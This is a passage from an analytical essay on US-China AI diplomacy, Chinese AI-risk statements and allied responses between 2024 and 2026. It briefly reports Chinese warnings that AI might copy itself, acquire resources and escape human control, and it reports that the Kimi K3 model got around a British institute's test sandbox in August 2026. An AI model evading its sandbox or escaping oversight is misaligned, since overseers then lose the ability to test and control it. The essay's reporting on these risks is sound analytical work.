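But the researchers disliked the terms. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears that someone would tamper with them or install back doors. The American government also took a share of the money, which could look like Washington profiting from every data center China built. The researchers saw what Americans considered a concession as partly a new form of control. Beijing then let in few of the chips, which made it hard to say which side the test supported.

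Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons overlooks how differently the two technologies work. They also argue that the idea of a new Cold War oversimplifies the world and ignores every country except the United States and China. This second point counts against both the American commission's Manhattan Project and the idea that a "red telephone" between Washington and Beijing could take care of AI's dangers.

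### Xi on human control, and the *Qiushi* essay

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control," according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He raised the subject again with Trump in Shenzhen that November, and they agreed that people should be involved in military decisions.

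American diplomacy probably deserves little credit for Xi's concern. Chinese regulators had put a loss-of-control scenario into an AI safety framework in September 2024, when Biden was still president. They wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. In a 2025 revision, they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In the latest version, they warn that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

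The strongest Chinese warning came on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on November 27, so the editors apparently stood by it.

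The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and Qing Yuan didn't ask anyone to slow down. Much of the essay blames poor cooperation on "individual countries" that impose round after round of export controls and bypass the United Nations to form small clubs. Qing Yuan didn't name the United States, but few readers would have doubted which country was meant. The complaint was about rules and alliances, as Fu Ying's had been in Paris, and didn't mention slogans about winning.

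Two months earlier, Chinese voices had rejected very similar warnings from American companies as "fearmongering," according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The policies attached to the warnings explain much of the difference. Amodei had paired his warning with a request for tighter chip controls on China, while Qing Yuan paired the same danger with an attack on such controls. Each policy would help the speaker's own side. Listeners elsewhere could still separate the warning from the policy. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, took Anthropic's warning seriously but rejected its use as a cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

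Qing Yuan's essay was about human survival, but its plan for cooperation was timid. It proposed that governments begin with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, then move on to harder ones as trust grew. Xi had agreed to something far more sensitive within the week, so the essay was a poor guide to what China would accept from Trump.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, paid more attention to the capabilities of American AI models than to American promises at summits. He wrote on September 13 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems, and he called for stronger defenses.

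### What experiments can add

These sources record what people chose to publish, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment can measure belief more directly by changing one feature of a message and recording how much its credibility changes for the listener. Quek did this with threats of war. Adding a cost that the sender could recover by keeping its word raised a signal's credibility by 1.84 points on a 0-to-6 scale, more than twice the gain from any other kind of signal Quek tested.

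If Chinese officials reacted as Quek's participants did, the United States would persuade them best by paying early for things that are useful only if it keeps its promise, such as staff and secure equipment for the incident channel. It is doubtful that they would, because Quek's participants saw one clear message with a stated cost, while an official in Beijing sees dozens from speakers with different powers and has to guess what each one cost. The four mechanisms might still rank in the same order, but there is no good reason to expect their effects to be the same size.

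Private contacts may correct some misreadings. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, through two changes of US president. Participants can explain what a committee vote means, or which official matters, without having to impress an audience. But they can't commit their governments, and the number of rounds shows only that both sides thought the talks worth continuing.

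In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from officials and experts in both countries and found similar fears about AI that deceives people, copies itself or escapes control. Because they searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and said their collection was neither systematic nor comprehensive, it can't show how common these fears were. But it shows that they existed in China by 2024. They appear, for example, in a national security standard for generative AI and in a Peking University paper that called the default result of an intelligence explosion catastrophic.

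### The same test applied to China

China, like the United States, has sent conflicting messages at home and abroad. The clearest Chinese case involves the government's 2017 AI plan. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, describes China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal the plan announced. When foreign experts in Paris asked Fu Ying how China saw AI's risks, she said the plan emphasized safe, controllable and sustainable progress. The published account of her remarks doesn't mention the goal of leading.

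Chinese writers also discuss winning markets much as Americans do. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng urges the state to use "all available tools," including subsidies and diplomatic pressure, to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di has no power to do any of this, so his essay is about as much evidence of Beijing's intentions as the American commission's report is of Washington's. Zhou Li described the major powers as competing to seize the commanding heights of future development. He noted with evident satisfaction that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking.

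| Speaker and date | Main audience | On competition | On shared risk or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Chinese officials | Lead the world by 2030 | Safe and controllable AI, as Fu Ying described it |
| Fu Ying, February 2025 | Foreign experts in Paris | American efforts to block China do harm | Work together to keep AI under control |
| Huan Yu Ping, July 2026 | *People's Daily* readers | Give up zero-sum thinking | Build governance together |
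| Xi, July 2026 | Chinese and foreign delegates | Let AI run fast | Let it run steadily, under human control |
| Zhou Li, September 2026 | Chinese readers | Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones | Develop and govern AI together |
| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | Party members | Export controls and small clubs do harm | AI might threaten human survival |

The cooperative message also appears in China's domestic media. Huan Yu Ping (2026) told readers of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that countries had to discard "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games." China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued for caution. It ran under the words "Better slow than sorry." In a July speech that Xinhua reported to readers at home, Xi said AI was a fine horse that should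 run both fast and steadily.

Jake Sullivan had made much the same claim in 2024, using a comparison to railroads. Neither comparison covers what a government should do when speed and control conflict. Which one it chooses will show its priorities better than its speeches do.

China has taken some concrete steps. In May 2026, its regulators issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and saying that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese companies must spend time and money to comply. But jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Beijing hasn't announced a ban on attempts to build such a model. A model that trains its own successors is the most obvious route to the intelligence explosion that Qing Yuan feared.

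China's messages look more consistent than America's, but that consistency is weak evidence of sincerity. At Cruz's hearing, a Democrat asked what the country was racing for. A Chinese journal that depends on the Party's approval is unlikely to print a similar challenge to Xi, so foreigners have fewer independent speakers to check the official line against.

### Britain and Europe after Paris

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. The idea probably didn't come from Vance, though he may have made the change easier to announce. The United States didn't rename its own institute until June, so Britain had no American name to copy, and the British government had just given national security as one of its reasons for not signing the Paris declaration.

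The institute also kept testing models. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or isolated test environment, in which the institute was examining it. The institute's discovery shows that the government was still interested in whether AI can escape control.

Europe's shift toward emphasizing AI's opportunities was well under way before Vance arrived. University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) describes innovation and investment as central themes of Macron's summit and says Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on what AI could offer. France had dropped "safety" from the summit's title by May 2024. Europeans also had their own reasons to worry about falling behind. Only 13 percent of EU companies use AI, by Zhou's figures, and Europe imports 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia.

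Zhou describes a €20 billion European fund for large AI computing centers and a policy of using several suppliers, including Chinese open models, to reduce dependence on American suppliers. He has an interest in presenting Chinese models as welcome in Europe. If he is right, some Europeans took Vance's advice to build but ignored his advice about whom to buy from. The EU also kept its AI Act, which it is applying in stages. American pressure probably affected the speed and tone of Europe's shift more than its direction.

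### Middle powers look for other partners

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, delegates from Europe, Canada and India discussed a growing fear of depending on the United States. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) traces much of this fear to Trump's threat to take Greenland by force and his doubts about NATO. Race language about AI mattered less. An ally that worries about losing American protection will also worry about running its hospitals on American software, regardless of what Kratsios says about AI.

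Kratsios answered that complete self-sufficiency was "unrealistic for any country" and that America was the only AI superpower able and willing to help. His offer became less appealing in November, when the Commerce Department required new licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. The Straits Times has reported that Singapore is considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. Beijing has been courting such countries with the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

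France tried another way to bypass the American government with November's Paris Call. Only six governments signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did too. Other countries can evidently get American companies to make promises even when the American government does not take part.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that the rest of the world has little leverage because almost all frontier development happens in the United States and "a little bit in China." The American and Chinese governments seem to share this view. Liu expects that Washington may brief its allies after making deals with Beijing instead of consulting them first, and that the allies will worry about deals made without them.

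Leicht is right about who builds the models, but the United States can't hold back Chinese chipmaking on its own. The MATCH Act aims to align allied export controls with American ones because companies in allied countries make some of the machines that China needs. Those allies could ask for a say in the AI talks in return for their help.
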